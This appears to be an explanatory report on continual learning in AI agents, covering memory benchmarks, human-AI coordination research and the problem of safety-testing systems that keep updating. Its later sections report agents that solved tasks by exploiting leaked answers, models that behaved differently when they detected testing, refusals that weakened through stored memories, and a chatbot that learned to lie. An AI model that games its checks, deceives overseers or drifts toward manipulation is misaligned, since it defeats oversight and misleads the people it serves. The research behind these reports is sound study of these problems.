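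In sales forecasting, the agent failed in the opposite way, by overreacting to the latest result. After one round it decided that its forecast for a king-size bed frame in New York had been too high, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round it decided that this was too low and forecast 321, rising by about 16% a year to 580. A person who had seen both results would probably have chosen a forecast in between. The flat forecast lowered the agent's overall score only from 0.945 to 0.936, but an agent that keeps overcorrecting isn't building on its experience.

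An agent can also fail when it has the right information in memory. In the survival task, each study measures only some of the relevant traits, so the agent has to combine evidence from several. By the 15th set of data, one agent with a notepad had seen three earlier studies that measured the missing traits. But it dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave them all the same survival estimates. It scored 0.005, while the best possible average is 0.162. No system did well on this task. One reason may be that the agent gets no scores between studies, which fits poorly with the benchmark's condition that the agent should get useful feedback.

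Asawa and colleagues split the gain in two to separate keeping old knowledge from acquiring new knowledge. *Stability* is the gain on the first problem after a change, when only older experience can help, and *plasticity* is the gain on the problems that follow. Sonnet with a notepad had the most stable learning, while GPT-5.4 with its whole history carried almost nothing across the changes. These estimates rest on few problems. In the radio task, for example, only two of the 90 scans come right after a change.

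Storing experience outside the network avoids the forgetting that weight updates cause, but a similar problem arises when the agent retrieves that experience. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found that old and new experiences compete for limited space in working memory. Suppose an agent using Mem0 has 12 notes about electronics prices from before the migration and one from after it. If the old notes match the question more closely, all ten notes that Mem0 retrieves will be out of date. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes *functional forgetting*, in which a useful note is still in storage but ranks too low to be retrieved.

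### Later entries

In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with no entry for Claude Fable or GPT-6. Some figures had changed. Sonnet with its whole history now had a gain of 24.1%, tied with Claude Code, and the reward for Opus 4.7 had risen from 10.2% to 18.3%. The ranking therefore covers models from the first half of 2026 and is of little use for judging the best current ones.

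The closest evidence on Fable comes from its developer, Anthropic, which reported in June that a persistent file of notes improved Claude Fable 5's play in Slay the Spire, a card game, three times more than it improved Opus 4.8's. This suggests that newer models may be better at using their own notes. But a result from one game, reported by the company that sells the model, is weak evidence about work with databases or patient records. The ratio also doesn't show how much of the possible improvement either model achieved.

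Other researchers have built longer or broader tests. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five streams of 100 tasks each and also compares an agent that keeps its experience with one that starts afresh. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles, with 120 series of five linked assignments.

### When the tasks have little in common

A gain of zero is hard to interpret, because the memory may be bad or the earlier tasks may have contained nothing useful. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this by controlling how the tasks in a stream relate to each other. In its *compositional* streams, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In a coding stream, for example, an early task might require a function that a later task needs again. In its *naive* streams, earlier tasks may contain nothing that later ones can reuse.

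In a comparison of memory designs on coding, research and language tasks, naive streams of unrelated tasks barely separated good designs from bad ones, while compositional streams showed more clearly which designs helped an agent learn. Memory often helped little, and sometimes did harm, on naive streams and held-out tasks. A test on unrelated jobs could therefore mislead a company choosing a memory system, but the company also needs to know how the memory will perform when its jobs really are unrelated.

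In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) studied that situation by chaining tasks from existing benchmarks, which Asawa advised against. They asked whether an ordinary long session helps or harms an agent, so they didn't need tasks designed to teach anything. The agents handled up to 20 errands in a simulated smartphone, or up to 40 software issues from one project, without a reset. Every agent also did each task from a fresh start, which gives the same comparison as the gain metric.

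Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well in long sessions as from a fresh start, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 became less reliable on the software issues, though. Its average barely changed, but the share it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points. All three models also wrote 20% to 60% less text per task, partly because they reused what they already knew.

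Some of what the agents reused was wrong. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. It reused the saved script for later tasks without checking whether there were more than 130 contacts. Across the three models, runs with fixed limits like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. Froger and colleagues didn't assign the scripts at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

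They also enlarged the models' working memory so that a software session could keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history. Every model did worse. Opus 4.6 fell 7.1 points below its fresh-start result, and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1 points. This supports Asawa's caution about keeping everything, although the tasks differ from those in Continual Learning Bench.

An agent can also learn unwanted behavior from experience. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a configuration mistake had left the reference solutions in the project's hidden history. The agents discovered this on early tasks and were solving every issue by the third. They never did so from a fresh start, because each reset erased the discovery. The gain metric would therefore have counted the cheating as a large improvement from learning.

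### Training on long sessions

Developers usually train agents on one task at a time, so the agents get little practice at handling their own old files and mistaken notes. Froger and colleagues' method, *sequential reinforcement learning* (Seq-RL), provides that practice. Training starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens in which the untrained model worked through other tasks and failed most of them. The model then attempts the next six tasks in a row. It does this eight times from the same starting point, and Seq-RL uses the rewards to compute a policy gradient update.

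The reward for each task except the last also depends on the tasks that follow:

Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average r over the later tasks)

Here rᵢ is the score for task i itself. If the model scores 1 on a task and averages 0.6 on the later ones, the reward for that task is 0.94. If it also leaves behind a faulty script that lowers the later average to 0.2, the reward falls to 0.88. Training therefore slightly discourages shortcuts that lower later scores.

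Froger and colleagues trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a fairly small model, only on smartphone errands, then tested it on software issues as well. The table shows the percentage of software issues solved after each kind of training.

| Training | Fresh start | Long session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
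| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

Ordinary training on single tasks did not improve performance in long sessions, whereas Seq-RL recovered most of the lost performance in a field the model had never trained on. The Seq-RL model also kept testing its code, averaging 2.7 rounds of tests per issue in long sessions, compared with about 1.1 for the untrained model. Most of the benefit came from practising with a long history. A model trained on single tasks placed after such a history solved almost as many issues, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Training on sequences mainly shortened the model's output, by 21% to 41% across the three sets of tests.

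Seq-RL made the model's history less harmful, but on these tasks the model still solved fewer issues with its history than without it. The result also comes from a single model, and its weights stay fixed during use, as with the two-button policy.

The first evaluation on Continual Learning Bench likewise included no system that updates its weights as it works, so it can't show whether such updates would work better than notes or a long history. Asawa expects that they will in the long run and, like Javed, thinks developers will have to train models for continual learning from scratch. The benchmark accepts weight-updating systems, and Asawa and colleagues plan to add some.

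## Teams whose members change: unfamiliar partners and updates that break trust

The poker opponents in Continual Learning Bench have fixed habits, so what an agent learns about them stays true. What it learns about colleagues can go out of date, because they change their habits, sometimes in response to the agent, and newcomers replace them. If a colleague is an AI system, an update can suddenly change its behaviour.

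### Cooks that practise with copies of themselves

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studies unfamiliar partners in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points.

Some of the agents learned by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at Go, but Carroll and colleagues argued that assuming the other player is perfect is safer in competition than in cooperation. If an agent has prepared for a perfect opponent, a real opponent's mistakes can only help it. In their example, the agent scores 7 points instead of the expected 3, whereas an agent that relies on a perfect partner in a cooperative game scores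 1 point instead of the expected 8.

For comparison, the researchers trained another agent with a crude model of human play. The model imitated half of the roughly 16 games they had recorded between people in each kitchen. Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The researchers had excluded 41 games that were broken or in which people were not trying to cooperate. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

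Carroll and colleagues noticed that the self-play agents had rigid habits. In one kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top pot. If a person started filling the bottom one, the agent kept waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction for a given part of the job, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

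Walking clockwise is a *convention*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. Clockwise works as well as anticlockwise if everyone does the same. Two copies of one agent always agree, so self-play never penalises a convention that an unfamiliar partner could not guess.

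In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) later measured the problem without people. They trained ten agents separately in each kitchen and compared each agent's scores when paired with a copy of itself and with the other nine, a test known as *cross-play*.

| Kitchen | With its own copy | With other agents | With other agents, after more varied practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
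| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

For the last column, Gessler and colleagues collected positions from games between different agents, then had each agent practise from those positions with its own copy. Different agents never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention. Their cross-play scores still rose sharply in the three difficult kitchens, so most of the failure had come from unfamiliar positions. For example, if a person leaves plates on several counters, an agent that has never seen this may stand in a corner. Conventions may explain part of the remaining failure. In Coordination Ring, the agents with varied practice still scored 71 points less with each other than with their own copies.

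The size of the failure also depends on training details. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that standard agents in Forced Coordination scored 200 with their own copies but only 10 with others, far below the 138 in the table.

### Two learners that keep missing each other

Two agents that both adapt can get in each other's way, even though adapting to a partner seems the obvious answer. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor every morning. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Each robot follows the sensible rule of doing what the other did the day before.

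On Monday, robot A keeps left and robot B keeps right, so they block each other. On Tuesday, A keeps right to match B, and B keeps left to match A, so they block each other again. On Wednesday they swap again, and they will never pass if they keep adapting this way. Each robot correctly learns what the other did, but by the next day the other has changed its behavior because it learned too. If B had kept right every day, A would have needed only one correction.

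Each robot is part of the other's environment, so that environment is non-stationary even though the corridor itself hasn't changed. Learning less eagerly helps, whereas learning faster doesn't, because these robots already correct themselves completely after one failure. If each robot switches sides with a probability of 50% after a failure, there is a 50% chance that exactly one will switch and they will pass. This takes two more mornings on average, and from then on the rule keeps each robot on the side it used when they passed.

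*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case of this kind of tie, in which two Waymo cars failed to coordinate in 2024.

The robots settle on a side by chance. If many pairs learn separately and then exchange partners, about half of the new pairs will block each other again. Training together solves the problem of two learners changing at the same time, but it can produce a convention that only those two share and that fails with a new partner.

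### Practice with many partners

One remedy is to train with varied partners that don't learn. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, called their version *Fictitious Co-Play*. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three checkpoints of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then froze all 96 and trained a new agent to cooperate with each of them. The separate training runs produced partners with different conventions, and saving early checkpoints provided clumsy partners without requiring more training.

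Training with the clumsy partners as well as the finished ones made the new agent a much better teammate. The agent and a stand-in for a human player delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with the finished partners. When the partner had learned nothing, the scores were 8.6 with the clumsy partners in training and 1.0 without them. In a study with 114 people, the agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human play, and people preferred working with it.

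All the partners that had learned anything had learned to pursue the same reward, but people may want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who wanted to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method that trains on several distinct conventions. The researchers tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. CoMeDi was the only agent with which people scored higher on average than with an expert human partner. The participants' conventions also varied, so an agent that had learned one typically human convention would still have clashed with some participants.

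### Avoiding conventions that a stranger can't guess

An agent can avoid arbitrary conventions instead of preparing for every one. Suppose two strangers must each choose one of ten levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they both choose the same one of nine levers, and 0.9 points if they both choose the tenth. Two copies of a self-play agent will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time. If one of them is paired with a separately trained agent, the two have a one in nine chance of matching and earn 0.11 points on average. The 0.9-point lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out.

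Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built this reasoning into training. *Other-play* looks for the policy that maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' halves of the policy and J is their expected score. φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that give the same reward, and E is the average over all such relabellings. In practice, the software gives the two players different random labels in every training game. If one player learns "always pull lever 3", the other's lever 3 is usually a different lever, so this habit scores poorly. Both players can still choose the lever with the 0.9 reward, whatever the labels.

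Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about what to play. Swapping the colours leaves the rules unchanged, so other-play shuffled them during training. Without other-play, agents scored 23.97 with their own copies but only 2.52 with separately trained agents, because one might use a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" while another took it to mean "play your second". Other-play raised the score with separately trained agents to 15.32, and also training agents to predict which cards were playable raised it to 22.07.

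They then recruited 20 people from a board game club to play one game with the best other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used to start training. Good cross-play among closely related agents therefore doesn't guarantee that they can work with people.

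Other-play also needs someone to list the relabellings that make no difference. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi and much harder for a hospital ward. Other-play also ignores labels that people find helpful. If one lever had a big red arrow on it, two people might well both choose that lever.

### Working out who the partner is

An agent can also keep several conventions ready and infer from its partner's actions which one to use. Suppose the cook in the ring-shaped kitchen knows two types of people, one that walks clockwise 90% of the time and one that walks anticlockwise 90% of the time. The cook starts with even odds. One clockwise move raises the probability of the clockwise type to 90%, and a second raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%.

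This works quickly if the person doesn't change. But after ten clockwise moves, it takes ten anticlockwise moves to bring the odds back to even, much as the route program's plain average kept it on the closed bridge. The remedy is again to allow for change. If the cook assumes a 1% chance before each move that the person has switched type, three anticlockwise moves are enough to make it about 90% sure of the switch. But it will also more often mistake a person who only stepped aside for one who has switched.

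The method has no good way to handle a person who fits neither type. It also infers the partner's behaviour as if it were fixed, although Carroll and colleagues saw people learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them.

### Teams that grow and shrink

In 2010, Peter Stone and three co-authors posed the more general problem of *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent must cooperate with teammates without prior arrangement. A typical example is a robot that joins an existing football team. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from their *zero-shot coordination*, where a policy built in advance must work straight away with partners designed for the same purpose. In ad hoc teamwork, the agent can usually learn about its teammates while working with them, and the teammates may not have been designed to cooperate with strangers.

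Most early work kept the number of teammates fixed. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, studied *open* teams, whose members join and leave during the task without notice. A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so a network built for three teammates has nowhere to put a fourth. Their method treats the team as a graph, with a node for each member and links between members. The same small networks process every node and every link, however many there are. The value of the whole team's actions is a sum:

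Q = Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

Qᵢ is the contribution of member i's action aᵢ, and Qᵢⱼ is the joint contribution of the actions of members i and j. A team of three has three single terms and three pair terms, while a team of five has five and ten. Another network predicts each teammate's next action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected total.

In a hypothetical kitchen, each cook fetches an onion or a plate, and each pair of cooks who fetch different things adds 1 to the value. The agent predicts that its only teammate has a 70% chance of fetching an onion. A plate is therefore worth 0.7 on average to the agent and an onion 0.3, so it fetches a plate. Then a newcomer joins who has a 90% chance of fetching a plate. A plate is now worth 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 to the agent and an onion 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2, so it switches to an onion without any retraining.

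In simulated tasks, the method clearly outperformed several alternatives. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) reports that it also generalised better to combinations of teammates it had not seen in training. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) extends the approach to settings where the agent sees only part of the environment. But the teammates in Rahman and colleagues' work came and went with fixed policies and did not learn, so the tests left out the problem of the two robots in the corridor.

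### Language models as strangers

Language models have read so much about how people cooperate that they might do better with strangers. Hayler and colleagues tested this with very simple games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game, which earns the pair a point or less.

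Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. Using the light earns 10 if both players attach the same meaning to it, but strangers who choose its meaning at random average 0. Many of the models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro treated cat as the natural meaning of "on", while GPT-5.2 treated dog as the natural meaning. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was a copy of itself. The share of games in which it removed the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, and in the rest it switched the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information about which animal it was.

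Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short written principle for their agents. Under one version, an agent should avoid any signal that it could swap for an equivalent one. With this principle in their instructions, the models consistently removed the wall. It reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it also made the agents too cautious. In games where the players had time to establish a signal by trial and error, the agents kept choosing the safe option instead.

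Newer models have done much better in more complicated games. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each model up to two hours to write a program that could play with unfamiliar partners. The model could test the program only by having it play with itself. The finished program played with programs from separate runs, which had no access to its work, and the model gave it no further help.

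The test used Gessler and colleagues' harder version of Overcooked, in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen and may not know the recipe. The table gives cross-play scores for three of its six layouts. In the first, one cook can show the other a recipe by preparing it. The second extends the cat and dog game. In the third, the cooks must agree on a signal while they play.

| Method | Showing a recipe | Cat and dog | Agreeing on a signal |
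|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 36 | −55 | −81 |
| Self-play with varied positions | 112 | −17 | −55 |
| Other-play | 47 | 4 | −3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1 | 46 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs | 191 | 137 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 196 | 134 | 172 |

The older remedies mostly failed here, and varied positions were no longer enough. The models' programs predicted what their partners would do, signalled their intentions and formed a new convention when the old one stopped working. Their code stayed fixed during play, so they adapted only through what they stored in memory. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its program with, much as Strouse and colleagues had done.

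Several things may explain the contrast with Hayler and colleagues' results. The models were newer, and they could revise their programs repeatedly instead of writing them in one attempt. Weaker models still did worse under the same conditions. Knowledge from training may have helped, although GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts when asked. Models trained on similar texts may also share assumptions about what an action means. People share many of these assumptions, but Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with people.

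They came closest in Hanabi, where a community-built bot follows conventions that experienced human players use. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with this bot, compared with at most 5.56 for the older methods. When the researchers gave the model a written description of the conventions, the score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. A newcomer can therefore learn a team's conventions by reading them, if the team has written them down. The teams in these games kept the same members throughout, so the results don't cover open teams.

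### A more accurate model and a worse team

An update can make a familiar partner less reliable in the cases where its user has learned to trust it, even if its overall accuracy improves. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is reliable. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its advice on those patients.

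Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers, who used advice from an AI called Marvin to decide whether boxes were defective. Workers earned 4 cents if they accepted Marvin's answer and it was right, and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, but they earned nothing when they did. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its answer earned 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

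Halfway through the 150 boxes, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin made mistakes only on kinds of boxes it had already been getting wrong, such as small blue squares, and their earnings improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on boxes it used to get right. These workers earned less than they would have without the update, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

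This can happen because a mistake costs the worker 16 cents, while a correct answer earns only 4. Suppose a worker knows exactly where the old Marvin fails and accepts its answer on the other 80 boxes in every 100. That earns 320 cents. In the worst case, all 15 of the new Marvin's errors fall among those 80 boxes. The worker then earns only 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, even though the new Marvin is more accurate.

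### Measuring compatibility and paying for it

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 90, but the new one gets 10 of the original 80 wrong. Both versions are right on 70 cases, so compatibility is 70/80, or 87.5%. The new version has corrected all 20 of the old errors, but its own 10 errors are all in cases where users had good reason to trust it. A different update could also be right on 90 cases by keeping the original 80 and correcting 10 of the old errors. Its compatibility would be 100%, but measuring accuracy alone would not distinguish the two updates.

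Ordinary retraining does not ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger set made the models better at predicting crime, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, but for one type of model, compatibility was 72% for crime, 66% for loans and only 40% for deaths.

Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective:

L_c = L + λD

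L is the usual error, and D counts the error again only on cases that the old version got right. If λ is 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts twice as much as a mistake elsewhere. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, which protects old weights, this method protects old correct answers and leaves the model free to change everything else. In tests on stored data, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility noticeably reduced accuracy. Bansal and colleagues did not test with people whether models trained this way improved the team's performance.

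The penalty is also the same for all users, although new errors on elderly patients don't matter to a doctor who sees only children. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried fitting it to each user. Averaged over users, the effect of eight versions of the method ranged from worsening the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 6.4% to improving it by 10.2%. One version improved it by 72% for one user and worsened it by 21% for another.

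A developer can also tell users what has changed. This does not reduce accuracy, but users have to read the notice and remember it, and the developer has to be able to describe the new errors. A notice like "Marvin now fails on small red circles" is easy to remember, but the new errors of a large neural network may not follow any rule that fits in a sentence.

Slower updates give people time to learn, but they leave known errors in place for longer. The schedule matters most for systems that update as often as Cursor's. Suppose each new version is 99% compatible with the one before, and the losses are independent and never reversed. After 50 updates, the system would still be right on only about 60% of the cases that the first version got right. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would never see a drop of more than 1%. Comparing the latest version with the one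 that users learned to trust would reveal the cumulative loss.

### Who should notice

Users can't easily notice that their expectations are out of date, because they see one case at a time and the new errors occur where they have learned not to check. In Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, members of Bansal's team write that developers currently update models without considering how people have learned to trust and use them.

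The developer can compare both versions before release, so it makes sense for the developer to calculate their compatibility and disclose where the new errors fall. But the developer rarely knows which advice a particular doctor has stopped checking. The hospital is in a better position to find out. It can run both versions on its own past cases and track how often advice that staff accepted turns out to be wrong. If that rate rises while staff accept as much advice as before, their trust is probably out of date. But this warning comes late. If the software predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days, the hospital has to wait 30 days to be sure that a prediction was wrong, and by then a system updated every five hours would have gone through 144 versions.

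Responsibility is harder to assign when both sides learn. Suppose the software learns from the doctor's corrections while the doctor learns from the software's mistakes. By the time the doctor starts double-checking elderly patients, the software may have improved on them and become worse on other patients, as with the two robots in the corridor. Keeping one side fixed for a while would let the other catch up, and software updates are easier for the developer to schedule than a doctor's learning.

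When the agents come from several companies, no single developer can run this comparison for the whole team. Hayler and colleagues' written principles depend on the companies agreeing on them in advance. Even then, each company can test only its own agent's updates, and a change that looks harmless in those tests may break a convention that another company's agent relies on. Whoever assembles the team would have to retest the combination after every update.

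## Safety tests of a system that keeps changing

A company that retests a team after every update is checking whether its members still work well together. Safety testers check other things, such as whether a model will write malware, but their results also apply only to the version they tested, and a system that keeps learning soon differs from that version.

### A coding assistant that outgrows its test report

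The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. If the developers froze its weights, these findings would hold until the next version. But CodeBot updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so six months later it is no longer the model the evaluators tested.

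By then, CodeBot may have changed even if no one has attacked it. It may have become better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers used it for legitimate work. It may refuse less often because users who objected to a refusal usually had a good reason for their request. Or it may have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and become more careful with testers than with everyone else.

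All three developments are hypothetical, but researchers have observed parts of them. Refusals have weakened in several experiments with systems that kept learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which AI systems detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour, although this research doesn't show that a deployed system would learn to do so from its users. The evidence on growing capabilities is less direct. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, point out that adding computer code to a language model's training data improved its reasoning in ordinary language. Learning one skill can therefore improve another, but in this case the learning took place before release. Cursor's Composer is the real product most similar to CodeBot, and Cursor tests each checkpoint before releasing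 it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative applies this argument only to weight updates, from which developers can't reliably remove a harmful pattern. But test results can also become outdated when only the memory changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also count learning through working memory and stored notes as continual learning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing the whole deployed configuration, since memory settings and standing instructions can change what a fixed model does from one session to the next.

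### What 3,000 clean tests can show

If a model fails each test independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5%. Testers who see no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

The result of a safety test holds only for the version tested and for the mix of situations in the test. If one request in 10,000 asks for malware, a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing none. Testers therefore write dangerous requests themselves, and have to guess what future users will ask.

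If the same assurance about each checkpoint takes 3,000 tests, a company that releases one every five hours would need to run 14,400 tests a day. Chan (2026), in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, imagines a more extreme case, in which every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, which would need 2.16 billion tests. Chan concludes that current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually.

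Testers could save work by reusing some evidence from earlier versions. Suppose they know that each update changes the outcome of at most 0.01% of the tests. The failure rate can then rise by at most 0.01 percentage points per update, so a rate that starts below 0.1% will still be below 0.2% after ten updates. A company that accepts a failure rate of 0.2% could run 3,000 tests every ten updates, or 1,440 a day.

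It is hard to know that the updates are that small. To show it by testing, the company would have to compare the old and new versions on about 30,000 cases, ten times as many as a full retest, and find no difference. Each comparison might take less work, because it only requires checking whether an answer has changed, not judging whether it is safe. But a language model's answers vary even without an update, so a changed answer may not be due to the update. The evidence that an update is small therefore has to come mainly from how the developers made it.

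### Refusals that fade

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had trained themselves on coding exercises they had written. All of these models became less safe, even though the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a longer test, two small Qwen2.5 models were checked every ten training steps, and their share of safe answers declined gradually over 200 steps. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

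The researchers also found that memory could weaken refusals without any change to the weights. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model spent three rounds solving software problems and summarising useful strategies. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests was 99.4% beforehand and 54.4% with the summaries in its working memory. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%. The strategies came from ordinary software repairs, so a person reviewing them might not have noticed a problem.

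The decline can also be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, Shao and colleagues gave an agent ten test queries after every ten rounds of work. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Ten queries give only a rough measurement, but a tester who checked the agent at round 50 would have had no warning.

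Ordinary training on harmless data can have a similar effect. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on four tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The models learned by imitating example answers, not by reinforcement learning. Before this training, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 2.1% of a set of harmful requests, compared with an average of 36.7% over the four stages of training.

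Reinforcement learning may do less harm to a model's safety when a computer can check the answers. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models trained with rewards for correct mathematics or working code. Two automatic judges scored the models' answers to 1,418 unsafe prompts from five collections. The models' safety stayed the same or improved while their reasoning got better.

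Their explanation starts from the policy that this kind of training aims for:

p*(r) = p₀(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

Here r is a type of answer, p₀ is its probability before training, and p* is its probability in the ideal trained policy. The chance that r earns the reward is g, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model has two equally likely types of answer: A, which always earns the reward, and B, which never does. If β is 1, training raises the probability of A to 73%. If A and B are equally safe, the model's average safety doesn't change. But if A is safe 90% of the time and B is always safe, average safety falls from 95% to 92.7%.

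Cho and colleagues prove that safety stays constant if it is statistically independent of success. That independence is plausible for school mathematics, but much less so for a coding assistant that learns from accepted edits. When a user asks for malware, the safe response is to refuse, but a refusal produces no edit and so receives no reward.

Checkable rewards don't guarantee safety either. The self-trained models that became less safe had trained on coding tasks that a computer could check. They wrote those tasks themselves, whereas the models that Cho and colleagues trained used an existing set of mathematics problems. The two papers differ in too many other ways to show whether this difference explains the conflicting results.

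### How an agent's goals might change

An assistant that refuses less often may still be trying to do what its developers intended. Some safety researchers worry that an agent's goals could also change after release, and have proposed three ways this could happen.

The first possibility is that an agent learns from badly chosen situations. Developers can remove training exercises that reward bad behaviour, but after release the agent learns from whatever its job involves. An agent rewarded for sales could become manipulative, just as lawyers paid by the hour may become less honest about their hours. This possibility has the most experimental support. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, a chatbot trained with simulated users learned to lie about bookings. Training can also have effects that seem unrelated to its purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began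 to mention goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. They also cite models that misbehaved in many ways after training on a few specific kinds of bad behaviour.

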